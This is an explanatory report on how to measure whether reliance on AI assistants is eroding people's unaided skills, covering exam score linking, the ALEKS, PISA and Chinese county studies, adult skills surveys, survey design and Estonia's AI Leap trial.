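Most exams need new questions each time, and examiners can't make two papers exactly equal in difficulty. Score linking corrects for the difference. Suppose students average 60% one year and 62% the next. They may have improved, or the second paper may have been easier. To tell which, examiners include the same twenty questions in both papers. If students answer 70% of these correctly in the first year and only 66% in the second, the second group is weaker, and the rest of its paper was easier.

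A statistician can then estimate how hard each new question is from how well people with similar results on the shared questions answered it. The statistician can use these estimates to put both papers on one scale, where a score of 500 means the same level of ability in either year.

Each link is an estimate, so errors build up over a long series. If the typical error is 3 points for one link and the errors are independent, it is about 6 points for four links (3 × √4), because the combined error grows with the square root of the number of links. A small change over a decade can therefore be harder to establish than the same change between two neighbouring years.

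### A mathematics platform with and without supervision

ALEKS is an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. It records how long they study and runs a placement test, which some students take under supervision. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ALEKS data to look for the effects of chatbots.

The study compared the time students spent on word problems and on graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are harder to give to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. Something that affected all studying, such as a new timetable, should have changed the time spent on both.

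The researchers analysed 3.2 million learning records from 2015 to 2025. The table shows how much less time students spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

| Students | Change in study time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
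| Grade 5 (about age 10) | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |

Rismanchian and colleagues tested whether students had become more efficient, using 12.2 million response times from the placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student may take. Without supervision, response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. They didn't change under supervision, where they should also have fallen if students had simply become quicker.

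The researchers then asked whether students knew less. The test normally chooses each question based on a student's earlier answers, which would bias the comparison, so the researchers used only the one question in thirty that the system assigns at random. Over the eleven quarters, the odds that a supervised student answered a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to the odds for graph problems.

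A 25% fall in the odds of a right answer means a smaller percentage fall in the share of questions answered correctly. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If students would otherwise have got 70% of these questions right, the odds would have been 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. Taking away a quarter leaves 1.75, which corresponds to 1.75 / 2.75, or about 64% correct.

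The estimate is also imprecise. The interval runs from a 44% fall in the odds to a 2% fall, so the 64% could be anything from 57% to just under 70%. The data are 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, which is on average fewer than five answers per question per quarter. The main analysis assumes the effect grew steadily after ChatGPT's release. In a comparison of the averages before and after the release, the odds were 18% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

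Without supervision, by contrast, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, which would raise a 70% success rate to about 81%. A college that looked only at these scores would have concluded that its new students were getting better at word problems.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use explains why supervised scores fell while unsupervised scores rose. But the two changes could have separate causes. Word problems probably demand more reading than graph problems, and teenagers' reading was getting worse over the same period, so poorer reading could have lowered the supervised scores while chatbots raised the unsupervised ones.

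The study also never observed anyone using AI, and the students whose study time it measured were not the ones who took the placement test. Four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. FutureEd, an American education think tank, notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed. The evidence for faster work without supervision is strong because it comes from millions of records. The evidence for lost knowledge would be weak by itself, but it agrees with the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues.

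### Fifteen-year-olds in 91 countries and economies

PISA, the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment, comes closer to a record for whole populations. It gives 15-year-olds supervised tests at school in reading, mathematics and science, and links the scores so that rounds can be compared. According to the OECD, more than 760,000 students took part in 2025, representing about 33 million in 91 countries and economies.

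NDTV's *Are Teenagers Becoming Weaker Readers In Digital Age?* reports that the average reading score in OECD countries fell from 489 in 2015 to 461 in 2025. The OECD (2026) equates this drop with about one and a half years of learning. Mathematics scores fell by 22 points over the same decade, while science scores were stable between 2022 and 2025 after an earlier decline.

Press reports differ on the average. Cyprus Mail's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026) gives a reading score of 466 for 2025, perhaps because it uses a different group of countries. A trend has to cover the same countries throughout, or the average may change just because a country has joined or left.

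PISA also has something like an adequacy threshold, Level 2, which the OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026) describes as the minimum that all students should reach by the end of secondary education. NDTV reports that the share of students below this level in reading rose by 10 percentage points in ten years. This figure is more useful than the fall in the average for judging who could manage alone, although we can't infer from it whether a particular student could understand a tenancy agreement.

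Chatbots can't have started the decline, since reading scores peaked around 2012 and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but they may have added to it. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, reading scores fell particularly steeply between the 2022 and 2025 rounds, which is when students took up AI. Other changes in that period could also be responsible, and two scores aren't enough to separate one cause from another.

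The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* explains that PISA scores reflect everything students have learned up to age 15, so they can't be attributed to a single moment or policy. Students who took the 2025 test were about 12 or 13 when ChatGPT came out and had learned to read years earlier. Each round also tests different students, so if some read badly, PISA can't show whether they lost the skill or never developed it.

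The OECD asked students about AI, and 46% said they used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Peoples Gazette (2026) reports that students who never or almost never used AI to draft texts scored 509 in science, while those who did so daily scored 481. But students who used AI weekly to help them learn did about as well as non-users, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. Frequent users did slightly better than others if their schools had taught them to judge AI-generated information, but advantaged students were more likely to get such lessons.

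These comparisons have the same weakness as the surveys of GPS users. Students who struggle with writing may be the ones who ask AI to draft their essays, so they might have scored lower anyway. The difference in science scores is also hard to reconcile with the average science score, which held steady while AI use spread. Either AI has had little effect on average scores or something else offset it.

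Some reporting claims more than this evidence supports. Hannon's *AI Use Contributes to Global Decline in Student Reading Skills, OECD Says* presents AI as one of the causes of the decline in reading skills. In its own announcement, the OECD says only that students who didn't use AI for drafting outperformed those who did, and that schools should use the technology with care.

### One county in China

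Researchers have a better chance of finding a cause if they know when each student started using AI. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in a county in central China. In June 2025, about 80% of the students said they had used generative AI and gave the month they started. The researchers combined these answers with up to three years of homework and exam results, then compared changes in scores between students who had started using AI and those who never had.

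AI users and non-users had almost the same exam scores beforehand. Six to ten months after starting, the users' homework scores were 18% higher and their time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to about 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Teachers set and mark these exams and could make them easier over the years without anyone noticing. That would hide a decline in the average, but it matters less for this study because users and non-users sat the same papers.

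In the study, the average fall among all AI users was about 7% in both the senior high school and college entrance exams. The larger falls often quoted from it, 24% for senior high school and 18% for college, apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. Few students used it in 2023, so those estimates depend on a small group of early adopters. Strömberg and colleagues think the damage builds up slowly because entrance exams cover several years of material, much of which recent adopters had learned without AI.

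Of the students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework faster than almost all non-users, and these students did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores. This fits the withdrawal experiments, where people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers. But students chose how to use AI, and those who still did the work may have been more closely supervised at home.

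The main difficulty with the study is the size of the effect. The 20% fall in the monthly average is 1.4 standard deviations, partly because averaging across subjects reduces the spread of scores. In mathematics alone, the fall was 0.84 standard deviations. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, the economist Gabriel Demombynes calls the overall effect "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. Students also spent only two or three fewer hours a week on homework, about 5–6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that homework is an especially valuable form of practice, and that students who outsource it may also learn less in class.

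Demombynes suggests another possible cause. Many parents in parts of China leave home to find work, which might lead a child both to start using AI and to fall behind at school. The researchers found that only five students without AI had ever had a fall as large as 20% in six months, so such shocks can't account for most of the result, though they could account for some of it. The students also reported when they started using AI from memory or from their account records, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

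The estimates imply that AI had lowered the whole county's average monthly exam score by 9.9% by June 2025. A linked exam taken every year could have tested this directly. If scores on such an exam had held steady both in the county and in similar places with less AI use, the estimate would be too high.

### Adults

The Survey of Adult Skills is the closest thing to PISA for adults. Interviewers visit a random sample of people, usually at home, and have them work through problems on a tablet. The interviewer's presence makes it hard to ask a chatbot for help. About 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies took part in the 2023 round. Across the OECD countries, adults averaged 260 out of 500 in literacy and 263 in numeracy, and about a quarter were at or below the second-lowest level in literacy. Literacy had improved significantly only in Denmark and Finland since the previous round,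 which was about a decade earlier in most countries.

AI can't have had much to do with this, because the interviews took place between autumn 2022 and summer 2023. The results are more useful as a baseline, but the survey is repeated only about every ten years, which is far too rarely to give early warning. A decline in adults' skills that began in 2024 might not show up in the results until the 2030s.

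The survey tests different people each time, but researchers can still follow a generation. People aged 25 to 34 in 2012 were 36 to 45 in 2023, so comparing the average scores of those two groups shows how the generation changed, apart from the effects of migration, deaths and differences in who agreed to take part. Researchers can't follow teenagers in 2023 back in this way, so they have to compare each new group of teenagers with earlier groups of the same age.

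The survey leaves out everyone over 65 and people in prisons or care homes. In several countries, most of those invited did not take part, and statisticians can only partly correct for that. If people who find reading hard are more likely to refuse, the average score is too high.

Professional licensing tests are more frequent but cover fewer people. Nurses and lawyers in the United States take supervised exams whose scores are linked across years, so the results could show whether newcomers have weaker unaided skills than their predecessors. But most people pass once and never take the exam again, so a lawyer's score from 2015 is a poor guide to her present ability.

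Airlines retest their pilots, but some professions have moved away from supervised retesting. American specialists in internal medicine used to sit an exam every ten years to keep their certification. Since 2022 they have been able to answer questions at home throughout the cycle instead, and look things up. The new format may be a better way to keep doctors' knowledge up to date, but it measures assisted performance, so it can't replace the old exam as a record of what doctors know unaided.

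### What a gap between supervised and unsupervised scores can prove

In spring 2026, an economics professor at Brown University gave his class a closed-book midterm to take at home. After seeing unusually high scores, he supervised the final exam. The average among the 59 students who completed the course fell from 95.7 to 48.8, and he concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

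Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, considered other explanations, including that the final may have been harder or students more nervous. In either case, students who know the subject well should still tend to do better than their classmates on both exams. Topaz and Bahl estimated that the correlation between the two sets of scores should then have been about 0.4 to 0.7, but the actual correlation was 0.06. They also shuffled the final scores among the students many times and found that random pairings could produce a correlation as high as the real one.

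A student's midterm score was therefore almost useless for predicting how well they would do in the final. AI use could explain this, but so could a final that tested very different material. Topaz and Bahl conclude that one can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, how many students cheated or who they were. Of the 86 students, 27 dropped the course or skipped the final, so nobody knows how they would have scored under supervision.

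Unsupervised scores can overstate what people can do without AI and still rank them fairly well. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (Ding, 2025) reports on a university programming course whose 41 students averaged about 91 on homework, for which they could use AI, and 63 in supervised exams. The correlation between the two was 0.73, so the homework would have been useful for finding the weakest students but very misleading about whether students could manage without AI. Part of the difference may have come from the exams setting different tasks.

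Even before chatbots, people scored higher on unsupervised tests than on supervised ones. Topaz and Bahl cite an analysis combining 49 studies that found a gap of 0.20 standard deviations, which was larger when the answers were easy to look up.

An examiner could measure the effect of outside help by randomly assigning people to take the same questions with or without supervision, and including some questions that AI can't easily answer. Suppose people score 85 unsupervised and 65 supervised on questions they can paste into a chatbot, and 72 and 68 on the others. The 4-point gap on the others roughly measures nerves and other effects of being watched, so the remaining 16 points of the 20-point gap probably come from help. Questions that AI can't easily answer will get harder to find, because newer systems can read graphs and operate a web browser.

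Only the supervised scores can show a decline in skill. Like the difference between Ruth's two scores, the gap grows whenever the assistant improves, so even a perfectly measured gap doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill.

### How a series can go wrong

Candidates can use a phone or smart glasses to bring AI into a supervised exam. Suppose candidates' true average score falls from 60 to 58, while the share with a hidden device rises from none to 5%, and those candidates average 95. (All the figures in this part are invented.) The recorded average is 0.95 × 58 + 0.05 × 95 = 59.85, so almost none of the decline shows in the record. Examiners can check for this by comparing scores in rooms with stricter and looser searches, preferably chosen at random.

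Leaks do the most damage when they involve the questions that link the years. In the earlier example, students' results on the twenty shared questions fell from 70% to 66%. If five of the twenty had leaked and students got 95% of those right, the overall figure would be about 73%. The examiners would conclude that the students had improved and would adjust everyone's scores upwards. To guard against this, they can look for shared questions that have suddenly become easier than the rest, and keep a few that they seldom use.

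Changes in who takes an exam can move the average even if nobody's ability has changed. If four fifths of candidates come from a group that averages 70 and the rest average 50, the overall average is 66. It drops to 62 if the lower-scoring group grows to two fifths, as might happen when a university admits more people. Examiners should publish results for each group and calculate what the average would have been with the original mix. The class at Brown had grown from about 30 students to 86 after the professor announced the take-home exam, so comparing it with earlier classes was risky even before anyone left.

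Low effort can look like low ability when the result doesn't matter to the person taking the test. PISA has no consequences for individual students, and the OECD reports that 9% of them were "hasty" readers, who read fast but make mistakes, in 2025, almost twice the share in 2018. Response times help identify people who rush, but don't show whether they were unable to read carefully or didn't bother. In every round, an examiner could pay a randomly chosen group for correct answers. If that group's scores hold steady while everyone else's fall, the decline reflects a loss of effort.

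## Turning individual scores into a population indicator

Ruth left school years ago and doesn't need a licence to write letters, so none of these examinations covers her. Even if one did, her score wouldn't show whether she had a second assistant, a helpful neighbour or time to practise. A country would have to survey its adults to find out how many could manage without AI.

### A workable survey

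A survey of unaided ability could follow the fieldwork rules of the Survey of Adult Skills and also require phones to stay switched off. According to OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, interviewers encourage people to keep trying but don't help them. People may take as long as they like and use a calculator, a notepad and a pen. The new survey should also include people over 65, whom the OECD leaves out, because they too have bills to dispute.

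If each of the six tasks chosen earlier takes 25 minutes, all six would take two and a half hours, and many people would refuse or stop trying. But each person can do only some of them, because the aim is to describe the population rather than grade individuals. If a random half of the respondents plan a budget, their results are a fair estimate of how the other half would have done. The OECD does this too, testing each person in only two of its three subjects.

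Everyone should do the two tasks where failure could do the most harm, reading a contract and judging a health claim, so that the measurer can count the people who fail either. Each person then does two of the other four tasks. Four tasks make six pairs, so the interviewers carry six versions of the test and hand them out at random. Half the respondents do each of these four tasks and a sixth do each pair, which is enough to see whether people who can't check a bill usually can't plan a budget either. But because nobody does all six tasks, statisticians need a model to estimate how many people would fail three or more.

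For the assisted score, a random quarter of respondents also do one task with an AI assistant, on a new problem of equal difficulty. Half do this before the unaided version and half after. The measurer should record which model the respondents used, since next year's will probably be better.

After the tests, the interviewer asks whether the person wrote their last complaint letter themselves or had somebody else or an AI write it. The interviewer then asks what the person would do if their own AI assistant disappeared tomorrow, and if every AI assistant did. Asking a friend counts as an alternative only if the person can name the friend, and paying a solicitor counts only if they could afford the fee.

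Half the respondents should be tested again the following year, with new people replacing the rest. Retesting shows which people have changed. If the returning respondents do better than the newcomers, they may have learned from the first test, or people with lower scores may have dropped out. The measurer can check the second explanation by looking at the dropouts' scores from the year before.

The last part is a regain-time test on one task each year. The measurer invites a random 400 of the people who fell short on that task to practise for pay until they reach the standard or have spent 20 hours. With 400 people, the estimated share who succeed has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Practice could take up to 8,000 paid hours in total, which is why only a small group does it. These people then have to leave the panel, because practising has changed the skills the survey was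 tracking.

### How many people to test

Suppose 70% of adults can read a contract adequately and the measurer wants to notice if this falls to 67%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, with a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none. For two separate samples, the number of people needed in each wave is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03²,

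or about 3,750. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The size of the fall appears squared at the bottom, so detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many people.

This assumes that each respondent is chosen independently. But interviewers save on travel by visiting several people in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble one another, so each additional person adds less information than the first. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for this. It is roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people tested in each neighbourhood and *ρ* is the correlation between neighbours' results. With a correlation of 0.05, testing 11 people in each neighbourhood gives a design effect of 1.5, and testing 21 gives 2. The survey then needs between 5,600 and 7,500 people a wave.

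The OECD asks for at least 4,000 to 5,000 completed cases, depending on how a country draws its sample. With 5,000 people and a design effect of 2, the smallest fall a survey could reliably detect is about 3.7 points. The OECD aimed for a 70% response rate in 2023, but actual rates ranged from 27% in Denmark to 73% in South Korea. At a 40% response rate, researchers would have to approach almost 19,000 people to get 7,500 tests.

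Refusals can bias the result as well as raise the cost. If 40% of people respond and 70% of them are adequate, but only 60% of those who refuse would be, the survey will report 70% when the true figure is 64%. When the OECD tried other ways of weighting its respondents to match the population, no country's average moved by more than four points on the 500-point scale. This is reassuring about education, region and the other characteristics that statisticians have on file, but it doesn't rule out bias from characteristics they don't record, such as how much people rely on AI.

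Results for smaller groups are much less precise. If a fifth of the 7,500 are disabled, the survey has 1,500 disabled respondents and could reliably detect a fall among them only if it were about 7 points or more. Countries in the OECD survey dealt with this by recruiting extra people from groups they wanted to describe, as Denmark did with immigrants.

### Linking the tests to usage records

The survey would show whether unaided ability is falling but not whether AI is responsible. Fan proposes a study that could provide more evidence on AI's role by linking people's conversations with an AI assistant to tests they later take without it.

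The study would recruit students who already use a general-purpose assistant for their coursework and who agree to share their records. Researchers would first test what each student can do unaided. They would then label every exchange with the assistant by topic and by which parts of the work the student did: planning, producing, monitoring, checking and correcting. Finally, they would test the students without AI on the same topics, including unfamiliar problems, once immediately and once after a delay. If a student had the assistant write everything about photosynthesis but worked through genetics alone, researchers could compare her results on the two topics.

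Two failed pilots shaped this design. In one, Fan tried to classify 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by the kind of thinking they require, using only the leading verb. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed with each other at 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but they agreed with the verb rule at only 0.49. The verb alone is a poor guide because "write" can mean filling in a template or composing an argument. The labels in the main study would therefore be based on the full descriptions, and people would check a sample.

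The other pilot used a public dataset that combines 181 university students' AI conversations with their grades. Students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI. The dataset also included too few students to compare different ways of using AI.

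The main study would need thousands of students. Trials have found effects of around 0.4 standard deviations, which a study can detect with about 200 people in two equal groups. In ordinary use the effect will probably look smaller, because people use AI to different degrees and the labels contain mistakes. Fan recommends planning for 0.1 to 0.2. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 800 people, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 3,100, before allowing for students who share a course or a college.

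Such a study still couldn't prove causation, since students would choose how to use the assistant. Fan would add an experiment that randomly assigns students to receive answers, hints, feedback on their attempt, or an evaluation of it. The case for harm would be strong if students who delegated more did worse unaided, if this held at several sites after adjusting for differences between the students, and if the experiment showed the same effect. Fan expects mixed results that depend on the task, the student's experience and the kind of help.

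A file that connects people's private conversations to their test scores would be attractive to an employer or a disciplinary committee. Fan therefore wants these protections settled before the study starts:

- Students can refuse without any academic penalty.
- Researchers hold the data, and the people who set grades or investigate cheating do not.
- Researchers delete the records after a fixed time, and outsiders can audit the labels.
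- Nobody uses the labels for an important decision about an individual.
- Researchers check whether the labels are wrong more often for multilingual or disabled students.

Software can label conversations without showing them to a person, which Fan considers necessary but not sufficient. Fan also thinks students and teachers should help design the study, and acknowledges that they had no part in the proposal. A study of adults should also keep the records from employers. People who agree to share their records may still differ from those who don't, so the linked group should be an extra sample, not a replacement for the survey.

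Employers could produce similar evidence. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper about investment in workers' skills, suggests measuring skill from tasks that workers do without AI, either because the firm holds some back or because the AI has failed. Firms would estimate the rate of skill loss from declines after periods of heavy reliance on AI. Tasks held back at random are the better source, because the tasks on which AI fails may be unusually hard, which would make workers look less skilled than they are.

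### What to publish

The published table should show assisted and unassisted results, regain time and alternatives side by side. The gap between the two scores can't replace them, because it also grows when assistants improve. The OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026) sets a precedent for reporting how many people fall short. It found that nearly one adult in three has low basic skills in literacy or numeracy, and that the share rose significantly in 11 of the 27 countries with two rounds of data.

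These figures are invented and cover one task, reading a contract. The last four columns divide each group into people who can do the task adequately now, people who could learn to within 20 hours, people who couldn't but could get help from someone who doesn't rely on AI, and people with no fallback.

| Group | Adequate with AI | Has a second AI service | Adequate without AI | Could regain it in 20 hours | Could only get help | No fallback |
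|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 92% | 80% | 70% | 14% | 10% | 6% |
| Aged 16–34 | 94% | 90% | 64% | 12% | 16% | 8% |
| Aged 65 or over | 85% | 55% | 72% | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| Poorest fifth | 88% | 62% | 60% | 14% | 10% | 16% |
| Disabled people | 88% | 74% | 58% | 12% | 19% | 11% |

Young adults and the poorest fifth score similarly on unaided tests, but twice as many of the poorest have no fallback. Young adults are more likely to know somebody who can read a contract for them. Anyone allocating help by test scores alone would have given both groups the same help.

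Averaging the assisted and unassisted scores would be a mistake, even though newspapers would report a single number, a minister would find it harder to ignore, and nobody could pick whichever score had improved that year. If the assisted score rises from 92% to 96% and the unassisted one falls from 70% to 66%, the average stays at 81% even though fewer people can do without AI. Unequal weights would not solve this, since choosing them requires a value judgement.

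The last column is a better headline. It combines skill, practice and help by counting the people who have none of them, so it needs no weights and is easy to understand. But it shouldn't appear alone, because it could stay at 6% while the unaided figure fell from 70% to 60% and the share who could only get help doubled from 10% to 20%. Many more people would then depend on friends or solicitors, who might all be busy at once.

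### Reading the results

Some combinations of changes are easy to misread.

| What changes | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted results rise and unaided results hold steady | Assistants improved and people kept their skill, though they would give up more by leaving | Which models people used in each wave |
| Unaided results fall while alternatives multiply | People depend less on one company and more on AI as a whole | How many of the alternatives would survive a failure of all AI services |
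| Unaided results hold steady but regaining takes longer | More of those below the threshold never learned the skill, or teachers have become scarce | What the same people scored in earlier waves, and what courses exist |
| Unaided results fall only among young adults | Fewer people are forming the skill | How earlier groups did at the same age |
| Unaided results and effort fall together | People may be less willing to try, not less able | Whether a group paid for correct answers also does worse |

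The average score can stay stable while a growing group of people does badly. Suppose everyone scores 65 one year. The next year, four fifths of them score 70 because they use AI to learn, and the rest score 45 because they have stopped doing the task. The average is still 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 45 = 65, but the share below a threshold of 60 has risen from zero to one fifth. The measurer should therefore publish this share every time, along with the scores of the weakest tenth.

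A small survey can miss a real fall, so "no significant change" doesn't mean that nothing changed. Trattner recommends deciding in advance how large a change would matter, then checking whether the whole 90% interval for the change lies inside that margin. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the share of adequate readers goes from 70% to 69.5%. With 3,750 independent respondents in each wave, the interval runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 1.2, so the measurer can report that there was no meaningful change. With 1,000 in each wave, it runs from a fall of 3.9 points to a rise of 2.9, so the result is inconclusive because the fall could be larger than the margin.

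### How the figures could do harm

Once a government is judged on an indicator, it has a reason to train people for the test. Adult education colleges might drill students on the four-page tenancy agreement that the survey uses, and scores would rise without anyone getting better at reading a phone contract. Teaching to the test would be visible if scores improved on familiar kinds of document but not on new ones. Whoever runs the survey can keep some problems secret and add new ones each year. Keeping a college's funding separate from its results would also help.

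The figures could also be used to blame people like Tom. An employer might ask applicants for their scores, or an AI company might answer complaints about an outage by saying that its customers should have stayed in practice. The survey's design gives some protection, because each person does only a few tasks once, which is too little to judge anyone fairly. The measurer should also refuse to give individual results to third parties. Publishing data on institutional causes, such as the share of companies that accept a one-page complaint form, would also help, because a simpler form can do more for Tom than forty hours of lessons.

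Disabled people would suffer most from a crude version of the test. If their results improve sharply when they get their usual screen reader or dictation software back, the test was measuring their disability. Interviewers should therefore let people keep such aids. The results should list people who need AI itself as an aid separately and note how secure their access is. The harm would be worse if a public service withdrew someone's AI support to make them more independent, so no benefit or service should depend on an unaided score.

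It is harder to say when encouraging practice becomes forcing it. A firm could require AI-free Fridays and report the hours as an achievement while its staff relearned something they would never need. The warning sign is that hours of practice rise but the share of people with no fallback stays the same. Interviewers can ask people whether they want the skill or would prefer another backup. Where unaided ability matters only as a backup, a dependable alternative is enough, and the rule for retiring obsolete tasks should remove the remaining unnecessary practice. A firm that needs its staff to cover for an AI failure has a better case for compulsory practice, but it should pay for the time.

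### Who has started

As of late 2026, no known survey of adults repeatedly pairs questions about AI use with unaided tests. The closest efforts track students.

PISA is the largest of these surveys. *AI helps students with work, but more use doesn't mean better scores* (Singh, 2026) reports that the 2025 round asked students about four uses of chatbots: summarising set reading, researching a new topic, drafting assignments and helping them learn. Across OECD countries, about 14% never or rarely used AI for any of these. PISA pairs these answers with supervised test scores, as this kind of indicator requires, but it doesn't follow the same students over time or measure how fast they could regain a skill.

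The 2029 round will add a test of media and AI literacy. Media and Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework* says it will assess whether students can engage critically and responsibly with media platforms and AI. This is close to the ability to notice a bad draft, which people need while using an assistant, but the test would not show whether they could do the work without one.

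Estonia has come closest to linking usage records with tests. Its AI Leap programme covers all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students. In late January 2026, the students started getting access to a version of ChatGPT that asks questions before it helps. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI that combines students' chat logs with standardised tests and tracks their persistence. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. The researchers expected to report findings later in 2026, but none were known by late November.

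The logs won't cover everything students do with AI. *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta*, an account of the first year in the Estonian newspaper Kuulutaja, reports complaints that the app asks too many questions and says some students prefer another app that answers at once. Students who delegate the most may therefore look like light users in the logs.

The trial uses tools that OpenAI built with Tartu and Stanford. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) explains that software labels what happens in anonymised conversations, and students take outside researchers' tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after they have access. ChatGPT delivers these tests, so a supervisor would have to make sure students get no help from it or from a phone. The tests also measure general abilities, so a student's memory score doesn't show whether she could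 read a tenancy agreement, although schools can add their own exam results.

OpenAI has an interest in the findings, and its role is growing. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* describes using the same tools in national programmes whose members include Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan and Jordan. A government that joins could ask an independent body to choose the unaided tests, hold the results and publish them whatever they show.

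Estonia has at least had the risks examined while the programme is still young. In *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom*, Sutrop describes an analysis by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics that lists 12 risks, including unreliable assessment and poor data protection. AI Leap calls the analysis independent, though the centre belongs to the university that is running the trial. The analysis does not assign responsibility for some protections, and Sutrop writes that Estonia still has to agree on who will put them in place.
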